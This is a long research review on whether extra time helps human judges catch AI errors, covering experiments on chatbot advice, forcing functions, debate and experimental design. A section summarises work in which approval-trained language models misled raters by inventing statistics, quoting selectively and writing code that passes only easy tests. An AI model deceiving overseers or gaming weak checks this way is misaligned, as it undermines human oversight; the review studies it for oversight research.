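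Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied bad advice more directly, in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved short problems, many with a tempting but wrong first answer. Most could consult a chatbot, and they did so on more than half of the problems. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points compared with having no chatbot, and a faulty one lowered it by 15.

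The second experiment added time pressure. A correct chatbot reduced the resulting loss of accuracy, as one would expect if AI help can substitute for time. A faulty chatbot lowered accuracy with or without time pressure. Extra time may have made this drop somewhat smaller but did not eliminate it, even though the problems were short enough for a person to solve alone.

### Whether people take the time they need

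If judges stop checking when it no longer seems worth the effort, anything that makes an answer look trustworthy will make them stop sooner. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observed this with clarifying questions, which AI assistants increasingly ask before answering.

In the study, 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. Each decision came with three firm requirements, such as having the lock installed within a week. Half of the participants received the assistant's recommendation directly. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the recommendation followed their answers. One of the three recommendations met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one, for instance by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

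The experimenters chose this type of error, a broken requirement, because it was easier to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the sources.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Time on the evaluation page | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
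| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations where the person named the error | 38% | 30% |
| Faulty recommendations where the person later reported noticing the error | 50% | 40% |

The recommendations were about 200 words long and took about 50 seconds to read. An average review of 55 seconds therefore left little time to compare the recommendation with the requirements, although both stayed on the screen during the evaluation. People could move on whenever they wanted after the first 20 seconds, so those who had answered questions chose to spend less time reviewing. They also reported less need to double-check, although their trust in the assistant was not significantly higher.

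The differences in time and acceptance were statistically significant, but the differences in naming and noticing the error were not. The people who answered questions seem to have become more willing to accept any recommendation, since they accepted about 15 points more of the correct ones and 13 points more of the faulty ones. The acceptance figures do not show that they were worse at telling good recommendations from bad. Their *d′*, a measure of that ability, was about 0.66, against 0.56 for the people who got no questions. Part of the reason they accepted more is that the recommendations suited them better, as they asked for changes on grounds of taste in 11% of cases, against 19% for the others.

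A comparison within the group that answered questions is more worrying. People accepted 60% of recommendations with an error on a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with an error on the remaining topic. They named the error in 23% and 37% of cases, respectively. Review times hardly differed, so they cannot explain why people missed more errors on the topics they had discussed. People may have regarded those topics as settled, or seen their own preference in the text and looked no further.

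The study therefore shows that an AI can shorten the time people choose to spend, but not that spending 26 fewer seconds caused them to accept more errors. Only an experiment that made some people spend longer could show that.

An AI can also discourage outside checking. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people to answer eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on four of them. People could follow links or search the web. Those who saw how uncertain the AI was about each step of its reasoning did this less than those who saw no uncertainty information. Accuracy did not differ reliably between groups, perhaps because the questions were so difficult.

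Time pressure can also leave people in the habit of working quickly. In the first of Swaroop and colleagues' two experiments, 159 people solved the alien puzzles in four five-minute blocks, and a timer appeared in every other block. People who had worked with the timer went on answering quickly after it disappeared. If judges behave the same way, an employer who extends a tight time limit may see little change at first, even if using the extra time would help the judges.

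Thinking longer also doesn't always help people use an AI's advice better. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer were more likely to reject the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Harder questions could explain part of this difference between slow and fast decisions. Higher stakes made people take longer, yet they tended to defer to the AI's mistakes slightly more.

### Making people answer first or wait

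Designers can make people take enough time when they won't do so on their own. Researchers call the methods for this cognitive forcing functions, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt quick judgments. With AI help, the usual method is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The methods that most reduce over-reliance on the AI also tend to be the ones people find most frustrating.

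In the untimed blocks of Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, as in the timed puzzles, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice copied it less, took longer and had almost the same average score. They took 17 seconds more than the 48 a puzzle otherwise took. Their over-reliance was 0.37 instead of 0.51, although this difference is not singled out as significant in the paper's tests.

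Giving a judgment before seeing the AI's does not always take longer. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared two versions of an X-ray reading task. Participants either saw the image and the AI's findings together or gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings. According to Swaroop and colleagues, the time people spent did not differ between the two versions.

Answering first does not always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing devices failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Slowing people down may help little if they dislike the thinking the delay is supposed to allow.

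Most of these devices add time and also change what people do with it, so their effects cannot show which matters. The forced waits in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment come closer to isolating time, because people had the same task and the same AI prediction at every limit. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) separates the two directly by having one group engage with the task before an AI assistant unlocks, while another simply waits for a comparable time. If both groups did equally well, a countdown would be enough, but if the first group did better, designers would have to give judges something to do while they wait.

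## The view that AI arguments can mislead judges however long they look

Extra time helps a judge reject a wrong answer only if the judge uses it to find a reason against that answer. A well-made AI argument for the wrong answer can prevent this, because the judge spends the time reading reasons to agree. On this view, judges given such arguments stop improving while their accuracy is still low, or even become less accurate the longer they study the argument.

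The diffusion model shows how AI arguments could mislead judges however long they look. In that model, accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which the evidence favors the correct answer, and an argument counts as evidence. Suppose the invented judge whose unaided accuracy rises toward 86% now sees an AI's argument on each question. The argument adds a constant push toward the AI's answer, 1.5 times as strong as the typical variation in evidence between questions (*h*), and the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time.

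| Time | No AI | AI argues for the right answer | AI argues for the wrong answer | Average with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 70% | 89% | 42% | 65% |
| 5 minutes | 81% | 98% | 36% | 67% |
| No limit | 86% | 99% | 33% | 66% |

When the AI is wrong, a judge's accuracy falls steadily with time instead of rising. Averaged over all questions, accuracy stays at about 66%, although the same judge could eventually have reached 86% alone.

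This result assumes that the argument keeps misleading the judge for as long as the judge looks. A judge who absorbs the argument in the first minute and then finds contrary evidence in the source would do badly at first and recover later. Experimenters have mostly shown people such arguments under a single time limit or none, so there is better evidence for a low plateau in accuracy than for a reversal.

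### Models trained to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They used three small models, each with seven billion parameters. Two of them chose between two answers to QuALITY questions and wrote an argument for their choice. The third wrote programs to solve exercises from the APPS collection.

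Wen and colleagues rewarded each model for something close to human approval. One question-answering model got its reward from a second model trained to imitate judges' verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debate study. The other got its reward from a model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers. The programming model earned a reward when its program passed the two easiest tests for the exercise. The researchers chose this rule because raters in a pilot had checked each program with only two or three simple tests of their own.

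The raters were 35 people from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 computing students with experience in Python. Wen and colleagues hired more but dropped those who did badly in training, including people who agreed blindly with the model. Raters had three minutes per reading question, with the story on the screen, or 10 minutes per program, which they could run on their own test cases. They did not know whether the model that wrote an answer had been through the approval training.

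| Task and source of the reward | Raters' errors before | Raters' errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judges' verdicts | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, raters ended up right only 41.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The models barely improved at their tasks.

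Raters became more likely to approve wrong answers in particular, not just more lenient overall. In the Chatbot Arena set-up, their approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points after the model's training, and their error rate rose by 7.4 points. If half of the answers were right both before and after training, raters approved about 17 more of every 100 wrong answers and only two more of every 100 right ones. The table shows a larger rise because its acceptance figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both times.

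The raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained model as the untrained one. They used the full three minutes on reading comprehension questions for both versions. They spent 558 seconds on average on the trained model's programs and 540 seconds on the untrained model's, and they wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's. In each set-up, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors when judging the trained model, so the increase in errors did not come from a few gullible people.

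The same figures show that the time limit was tight. People who use all their time might well use more if they had it, and three minutes of normal reading covers only about 14% of a 5,000-word story, or less once time spent on the argument is subtracted. Every rater had the same limit for a given task, so a longer limit might have closed the gap between the trained and untrained models.

Even the untrained model's arguments may have done some harm. In the 90-second experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges who had only the story were right 63% to 70% of the time. Wen and colleagues' raters had twice as long and were right 57% to 59% of the time. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the people, questions and scoring rules differed.

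### Which errors would more time have exposed?

Raters' written comments suggest why the trained models' mistakes were hard to catch. More time should help expose some of those mistakes more than others.

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the rater gave them as the reason for agreeing. A rater with a few more minutes could search the text and find that the figures weren't there. The trained model also quoted real passages selectively. A search would only confirm that these quotations exist, so the rater has to find the passages that change their meaning, which may require reading much more of the story. The trained model avoided contradicting itself as well, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending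 one answer and ended by defending the other.

Raters judging programs would probably have gained little from extra time spent writing more simple tests. The untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a rater wrote, but the trained model's could pass all three to five. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the exercise's full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, yet only the untrained model's program failed the rater's tests. The trained model also wrote more tangled code, which led raters to read it less and test it more. Raters who used the extra time to try very large inputs might have done better.

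When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct rather than for winning raters' approval, the models improved at their tasks and misled raters far less. Rewarding approval therefore seems to have caused much of the damage.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll raise a serious objection to the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, published in ICLR Blogposts. They report that the code cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The models that supplied the reward never saw the stories. The trained model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could earn more reward only by learning to sound right.

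Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-ran the Chatbot Arena set-up with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while getting worse at the task. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern still did not appear. They did not repeat the human ratings or test the other two set-ups.

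This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training on approval produces misleading models. It does much less to weaken the finding about judges, because raters with the story in front of them did accept about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in a model with a different training history. When raters had accepted a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem after seeing the answer alone, the model's justification led them to reject it 72% of the time. This share fell to 60% after preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The raters were language models, so the result concerns the justifications more than human judgment. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to give justifications that were less useful for telling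 right answers from wrong ones.

### Explanations for wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) come closer to separating the effect of an argument from that of time in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to decide whether claims were true or false, with no time limit. The claims came from a game in which people write statements, based on Wikipedia, to fool other players. Each person judged 20 claims with one kind of help, and 16 people used each kind.

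One group saw ten Wikipedia passages found by a search system. A second saw an explanation by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which judged 78% of the claims correctly. A third saw both. A fourth saw two explanations by the same model, one for the claim and one against it. The last group saw only the claim.

| Help | Accuracy when the AI's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
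|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |

The table sorts every group's claims by whether the single explanation was right, even for groups that never saw it. Averaged over all claims, people with the passages were 73% accurate and took 2.5 minutes per claim, while people with the explanation were 74% accurate and took one minute. On claims where the explanation was wrong, however, people who read it were 14 points less accurate than people who had no help.

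The group given both the passages and an explanation is the most useful for the question of time. They spent 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than the group given the passages alone. When the explanation was wrong, they scored 43%, against 54% for the passages-only group. This fits a lower plateau, since they were less accurate despite having the same passages and spending a similar amount of time. With only 16 people in each group, though, the 11-point gap has a standard error of about eight points and could be due to chance. On the remaining claims, people with both kinds of help did eight points better than people with passages alone, so the explanation did not lower their overall average.

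People also had evidence left to read. Ten passages of about 190 words each take nearly eight minutes to read in full, and even the slowest group took less than three minutes. People who had passages might have kept getting more accurate with more time, including those who had also read a wrong explanation.

In the group that had only the explanation, longer times went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.54). Extra time may have hurt accuracy, but the result could also be chance. If the correlation compares the 16 people in the group, one that strong would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and Si and colleagues calculated it for five groups, which makes a chance result more likely. Some judges may also have been both slower and less accurate because they were confused. People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they do not seem to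 have noticed which explanations needed more checking.

People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because they noticed that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). For example, one explanation called a claim false and then listed facts that made it true. Such contradictions were common in 2023, and judges who rely on spotting them will catch fewer errors as models write more consistently. The trained models in Wen and colleagues' study no longer had this weakness.

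In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Explanations increased people's reliance on the AI whether its predictions were right or wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the persuasive explanations, which slowed people down, also made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. One would expect this if studying a persuasive text does harm, but the text may have slowed people down and worsened their judgment separately.

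### When an explanation adds little

Judges who can work out the answer themselves may not need the AI's reasons. In Zhu and colleagues' human experiment, 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems. Each judged eight answers alone and eight with the AI's justification. They were right 83.6% of the time alone (127 of 152 judgments) and 80.9% with the justification (123 of 152), a drop well within chance. The result still counts against the idea that justifications must help, because a reader who can check a calculation step by step should be able to use a justification.

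Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied a longer task in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*. They asked 34 computer engineering students to look for badly written requirements, the sentences that state what a planned program must do, in two documents describing video games. Each document contained about 40 requirements, and roughly half had a planted or existing fault, such as a vague pronoun or contradictory numbers. Each student inspected one document with ChatGPT and the other without it, a week apart and with no time limit.

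Students took about as long with ChatGPT as without it. Their detection scores, which penalize both missed faults and false alarms, were about 8% lower with it. The uncertainty ranges of the two averages overlap, but ChatGPT probably did not improve detection. Students who took longer scored lower, but Broccia and colleagues think differences in skill or motivation explain this, so it is not evidence that extra time lowered scores.

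The size of the loss is also uncertain because one group used ChatGPT in the first session and the other in the second. With this design, an effect of ChatGPT produces the same pattern in the four averages (one per group per session) as a difference in how much the two groups improve between sessions. Broccia and colleagues report both an 8% loss with ChatGPT and a larger improvement in the group that started without it (12% against 7%), but only the assumptions in their statistical model separate the two effects.

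### Do opposing arguments protect the judge?

Supporters of debate can reply that most of these judges heard only one side. An opponent who points out a made-up quotation or a false step gives the judge evidence they might have missed alone. In the invented example, two equally strong arguments would cancel out, leaving the judge as accurate as one who had the same time and no help. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, debate would raise accuracy above that level.

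Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on scientific and technical claims that few people know much about. A typical question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research on them. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, played the debaters and the single adviser. The study collected 507 human judgments in total.

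People first chose between two statements and rated their confidence. They then read a three-round debate or questioned an adviser who defended one of the statements, and answered again. The experimenters had told them not to look anything up.

| Format | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
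| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the small drop with the adviser was not. After the debate, 19 of the 54 people who were wrong at first switched to the correct answer, while only four of the 38 who were right changed their minds, so people were not just guessing again. With the adviser, 18 people gave up a correct answer and 16 gave up a wrong one.

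The adviser made people much more confident but no more accurate. If people stop checking once they feel sure, a one-sided argument could also shorten the time they spend on a question. This is an inference, because Carro and colleagues compared formats, not time budgets.

How well debate protects judges is less clear. People who had read a debate ended up nine percentage points more accurate than people who had questioned an adviser, but with groups of this size the difference has a standard error of nearly eight points. Debate looks better if one compares changes in accuracy, since its judges gained 16 points while the others lost 2.5, but this is partly because the debate judges started so far below chance. Their final accuracy of 57.6% was only slightly better than guessing. Judges who began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has ever built a supersonic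 aircraft, improved from 20% to 44% but were still wrong more often than right.

A lack of time probably wasn't what limited these judges' accuracy. Each debater wrote at most 100 words per turn, so a full debate was about 600 words, which takes about two and a half minutes to read. Carro and colleagues excluded people who finished very quickly or failed an attention check, which removed many who had likely skimmed. The remaining judges could reread the debate but had no source to check it against.

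Khan and colleagues' judges could not open a source either, yet they scored far higher, even after hearing a single adviser. They saw verified quotations, which a debater cannot invent, and this may explain why even one-sided arguments helped them. The tasks and the AI models also differed, so this comparison isn't enough to establish that the quotations made the difference.

Other attempts to show judges both sides have had mixed results. In the two-turn reading experiment, judges who saw opposing arguments did slightly worse than judges who saw only snippets. In Si and colleagues' study, opposing explanations raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where it was right. They removed most of the harm from bad advice and much of the benefit from good advice. Whether they improve accuracy overall depends on how often the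 AI is right.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that people who took longer over their first choice were less likely to change it after seeing an AI's suggestion and explanation. Thinking before seeing the AI's argument may therefore protect judges from a misleading one, but it would also make them less open to a correct one. The people who took longer may also have cared more or known more about the question, which could explain why they kept their choice.

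Carro and colleagues also gave some judges extra time on the same debate. After answering individually, these judges discussed the question in small groups in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes and then answered again. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Combining the separate answers of three judges of the same debate, with votes weighted by confidence, was slightly more accurate. These combined answers were right 65% of the time, up from 46% before the debate. The discussion let judges see one another's reactions to the debate but gave them no new facts about the claim, so a judge who spent the same time with a reliable source might have learned more.

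## Whether judges use the time they are given, and what a fair test requires

A flat accuracy curve can mean that extra time does not help judges, or that judges did not use it. Most of Parrish and colleagues' judges submitted before their 90 seconds were up, while the raters in Wen and colleagues' reading experiments used their full three minutes.

Whether unused time matters depends on the question. An employer considering raising a limit from one minute to two needs to know what raters will do under the longer limit. A researcher studying whether people could catch more of an AI's mistakes with more time needs judges who actually spend it. The evidence that extra minutes add little comes mostly from experiments that measure the effect of a longer limit, while the claim that accuracy rises and then levels off is about what judges could do if they used the time.

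Researchers study the effect of time on judges in four main ways. They can let judges take as long as they like, set an upper limit, make judges wait before moving on, or demand an answer at a moment the judge does not choose.

### Letting judges take as long as they like

In the simplest design, researchers set no time limit, record how long each answer takes, and compare quick answers with slow ones. *Raising the Stakes* related people's decision times to their use of an AI's advice this way. The method is easy to run, and a company that logs its raters' times already has the data. It shows how long people choose to spend, but it can make extra time look harmful when it helps.

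Suppose a judge answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. The judge is quickly sure of the easy answers and spends longer on the hard ones.

| Questions | Time the judge takes | Accuracy | Accuracy if the judge stopped at 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 seconds | 90% | 90% |
| Hard | 90 seconds | 65% | 55% |
| All | 60 seconds on average | 77.5% | 72.5% |

Slower answers can be less accurate even when extra time helps, because judges may spend that time on harder questions. For example, a log that records only times and accuracy might show that 30-second answers are right 90% of the time and 90-second answers 65%, even though the extra minute raised accuracy on the hard questions by ten points. If a company concluded from this log that extra time hurts and cut everyone to 30 seconds, its overall accuracy would fall by five points.

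Allowing for the difficulty of each question reduces the problem but does not remove it. Krämer, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect*, studied 2,640 applicants to German medical schools who took practice tests without time limits. Their statistical model allowed for each person's ability and each question's difficulty. On pattern puzzles, quick answers were still more accurate, and the odds of being right were roughly a third lower for an answer that took twice as long. On verbal reasoning, slow answers were more accurate.

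The model does not account for a question being unusually hard for a particular person. An able applicant may get stuck on a puzzle that most people find easy, spend two minutes on it and get it wrong. Such cases link slow answers to errors even among equally able people on equally hard questions. The pattern also varied within the puzzles, where weaker applicants did better on hard items when they took longer. *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)* found that correct answers took longer than wrong ones on average in another collection of pattern puzzles. If similar puzzles can give opposite results, the relationship between time spent and accuracy is a poor guide to how giving people more time would affect their accuracy.

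Comparing slow people with fast people has a similar weakness. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* treats the ability a person shows on a test as depending on how fast they work, so a careful person of modest ability can get the same score as a hasty person of greater ability.

Psychologists have long known about this problem. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* reports that Wickelgren, who devised the standard curve, distinguished the "macro-trade-off", which appears when an experimenter imposes deadlines or other incentives, from the "micro-trade-off", which appears when a researcher sorts the answers from one experiment by how long they took. Heitz simulated an experiment with three deadlines in which average accuracy rose from 50% to 70% to 90% as the deadlines lengthened. Within every deadline, accuracy fell with time when he made wrong answers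 slightly slower than right ones, and rose when he made them slightly faster. The longer deadlines had the same benefit in both cases.

### Setting an upper limit

Most experiments on judging set a time limit and let people submit whenever they like before it. Assigning different limits at random makes the comparison fair, because it spreads easy and hard questions, and fast and slow people, about evenly across the limits. The comparison stays fair only if the analysis includes everyone who was given each limit, even those who answered in ten seconds. The result then shows how changing the limit changes accuracy, which is what an employer wants to know.

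An experiment with only one time limit cannot show how accuracy changes with the time allowed. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, met a list of requirements. Half had an AI assistant. Everyone had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff typically need about four. When the ten minutes ran out, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied. This kind of rule matters more under short limits, where more requirements would be approved only because time ran out, changing accuracy for reasons unrelated to judgment.

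People often leave time unused even when the result matters a lot. *Identification of parameters for electronic distance examinations* reports that veterinary students had 90 seconds per exam question and took 47 to 57 on average, and suggests cutting the limit to 60. But a 60-second limit could still be too short for some questions, even if the average is below 60 seconds. The judge in the invented example averages 60 seconds, and a 60-second limit would cut every hard question short.

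A time limit can affect even people who never reach it. Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, randomly assigned 295 French undergraduates to take an 18-question test of pattern puzzles with no limit, a 20-minute limit or a 10-minute limit. Almost everyone with no limit finished within 20 minutes, so the 20-minute limit should have made no difference.

| Limit for the whole test | Average time taken |
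|---|---|
| None | 11.9 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 10.1 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.0 minutes |

Students with 20 minutes worked faster from the first question and finished with about half their time left. They also scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than students with no limit. If scores follow a bell curve, about 64% of the students with no limit scored above the average student with 20 minutes. Unanswered questions cannot explain the lower scores, because the 20-minute group left only four blank in total.

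This is also a real case of the confounding in the invented example. In the random comparison, students under less pressure took longer and did better. Within the 20-minute group, however, slower answers were less accurate on the whole, so someone who only sorted these answers by time might conclude that students should hurry.

Gonthier suggests two reasons for the hurry. A visible countdown may cause stress, and students may save time from the start because they cannot know how long the later questions will take. A judge with a separate budget for each question has less reason to save time, so the effect may be smaller in judging experiments. According to the theory in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, someone who wants to answer in time should accept weaker evidence as the deadline nears, and should start doing so sooner if the deadline is short or uncertain.

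Researchers who assign time limits at random and record the time people spend can try to estimate how the time itself affects accuracy. Suppose that a longer limit raises the average time from 50 to 58 seconds and accuracy by one percentage point. Dividing the gain by the eight extra seconds gives 7.5 points per minute. The longer limit would then seem almost useless, even though the people who used the extra time benefited greatly. The calculation is valid only if the limit affects accuracy solely through the time people spend. Gonthier found that students under time pressure were less accurate even on answers that took equally long, so the assumption fails on his test.

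### Making judges wait

An experimenter can prevent early answers by keeping the judge on each question until its time is up, as Rastogi and colleagues did with waits of 10 to 25 seconds. If the experimenter assigns the waits at random, any gain in accuracy from a longer wait must come from what the judge did in the extra seconds. This design comes closer to measuring what judges could do with more time.

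An experimenter can control how long a question stays on the screen, but not how long the judge thinks about it. Rastogi and colleagues asked their 47 participants afterwards how often they had used all the available time. Fifteen said frequently, 24 occasionally, six rarely and two never. The software recorded the last click on an answer, but people may have stopped thinking well before it or continued after it. If many stopped early, the experiment understated the value of the longer waits.

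Idle waiting would probably be a bigger problem in tests that last minutes. A judge who finds the deciding sentence after 40 seconds but must wait until the five-minute mark may start another task or begin to doubt a correct answer. Accuracy might then fall with time because the test forces judges to wait. Paying for correct answers gives judges some reason to keep checking, but those who already feel certain will see little to gain.

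### Demanding an answer at a set moment

The response-signal method, which Reed developed for choices that take about a second, removes most of the judge's control over time. In a judging experiment, the screen would show the question, the answers and the source. A signal would sound after 30 seconds, 90 seconds, three minutes or five minutes, chosen at random, and the judge would then have ten seconds to answer. The time given for each judgment would be known, and the average accuracy at each of the four times would give four points on the accuracy curve.

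The random timing puts judges at a disadvantage when the source is long, because they can't plan how to read it. A judge who knows they have 30 seconds with a 5,000-word story will search for a name, but with 20 minutes they will start at the beginning. A judge who doesn't know how long they have must compromise, and may do worse at every length of time than one who does. The design measures how much information a person has picked up by a given moment, which is useful for testing theories, but it may underestimate how well judges would do if they knew their time limit.

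Heitz describes a variant, response-time titration, in which people less often have to hold back an answer they have already settled on. They answer most questions whenever they are ready, and a signal interrupts them on the rest. Because they cannot tell which questions will have a signal, they start each one as they normally would.

In such an experiment, a signal at two minutes would interrupt only the judges who are still undecided, and they tend to be working on the hardest questions. Comparing their answers with those of judges who finished early would bring back the confounding. The experimenter therefore has to count every question that was due to have a signal at two minutes, even if the judge had already answered.

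### Why each judge should have one budget

Testing the same people under several time budgets cancels out differences in their ability, but habits can carry over from one budget to the next. For example, the 159 players in the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues stayed fast after the timers disappeared.

Players whose first five-minute shift had no timers worked slowly in that shift. After a shift with timers, they no longer worked slowly when the timers were removed. Swaroop and colleagues concluded that people seem to learn to do the task quickly and keep doing so, even if it makes them less accurate. In their second experiment, each player therefore worked in only one condition. The choice of design mattered, as the scores of players without AI help show.

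| Design | Score without timers | Seconds per puzzle | Score with timers | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same people in both conditions | 0.58 | 63 | 0.59 | 41 |
| Different people in each condition | 0.66 | 86 | 0.51 | 44 |

Hurrying did not seem to lower unaided players' accuracy in the first experiment, but it lowered their accuracy by 15 points in the second. The groups were small, with about 20 people in the first experiment and about 23 per condition in the second. The 16-point difference between the two estimates has a standard error of up to nine points, so chance may account for some of it.

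A lasting effect of the timers explains the results better than practice does, though practice could also have made people faster in later shifts. Players without timers in the second experiment practiced for the same 20 minutes and still averaged 86 seconds per puzzle. Players with AI help were also slower without timers in the second experiment than in the first.

Putting the budgets in random order, as Heitz recommends, balances the effects of practice, but it does not stop judges from carrying a habit from a short budget into a longer one. That makes the conditions more alike and the value of time look smaller. Rastogi and colleagues gave each person all four waiting times, so they may have underestimated the benefit of the longest. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* worked both with and without a ten-second countdown, and some may have kept hurrying without it.

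That 2026 study is among the closest recent matches to the experiment the question calls for, but it compared only a countdown with no countdown. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned human judges to several time limits for checking an AI's answers.

### How many judgments a fair test needs

In the invented example, giving judges 90 seconds instead of 30 on the hard questions raises overall accuracy by five points, from about 72% to about 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, an experimenter needs

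*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

judgments for each budget. The 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. With *p*₁ = 0.72 and *p*₂ = 0.77, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.379 / 0.0025, or about 1,190.

The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, which would require 1,190 different people for each time budget. In practice each judge answers many questions, and better judges tend to be right more often on all of them. If each judge answers *m* questions, the experimenter must multiply the number of judgments by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between two answers by the same judge. If judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, *r* is about 0.05.

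| Questions per judge | Judgments for each budget | Judges for each budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,190 | 1,190 |
| 10 | 1,760 | 176 |
| 20 | 2,380 | 119 |
| 100 | 7,400 | 74 |

The experimenter needs at least 63 judges for each time budget, however many questions each judge answers. With fewer, one group may simply have better judges than another. Giving every group the same questions ensures that no group gets harder ones.

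Many studies of AI help are far smaller. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* collected 204 evaluations with the assistant and 204 without it, or 17 people per group at 12 cases each. Even if the evaluations were independent, this sample could reliably detect only a rise from 72% to about 83% or more. Rastogi and colleagues had 94 judgments of flipped predictions for each waiting time, enough to detect a rise from 48% to about 68%, and they found a rise to 67%. Parrish and colleagues collected about 2,200 judgments per condition for their largest group of questions, but every judge in their main experiment had the same 90 seconds.

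If judges use the longer budget on only a quarter of the questions where it would help, the five-point gain shrinks to 1.25 points. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so the experimenter then needs about 20,000 independent judgments for each budget instead of 1,190, and an experiment of ordinary size would show a flat curve.

Testing two time limits can show that more time helps, but not where accuracy levels off. Heitz says that describing the curve of accuracy against time takes at least three deadlines, which should span a wider range than the times people take when nobody hurries them. With 20 questions per judge, limits of one, five and 20 minutes per question would require 357 judges and, if they used all their time, about 1,030 hours of work. Khan and colleagues' judges worked about as many hours in their debate experiments.

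## How the value of time depends on how often the AI is right

A judge who checks an AI's answers improves on the AI only if they fix more errors than they introduce. When the AI is right more often, there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil, so the same extra minute may raise accuracy with a mediocre AI and lower it with an excellent one.

Suppose a question has two options and the AI recommends one of them. Let *p* be the AI-only accuracy, *a* the share of the AI's right answers that the judge accepts, and *r* the share of its wrong answers that the judge rejects. The judge can end up right in two ways. In a fraction *p* × *a* of cases, the AI is right and the judge accepts its answer. In a fraction (1 − *p*) × *r*, the AI is wrong and the judge rejects its answer, which leaves only the correct option. The judge's accuracy is the sum:

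*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*r*

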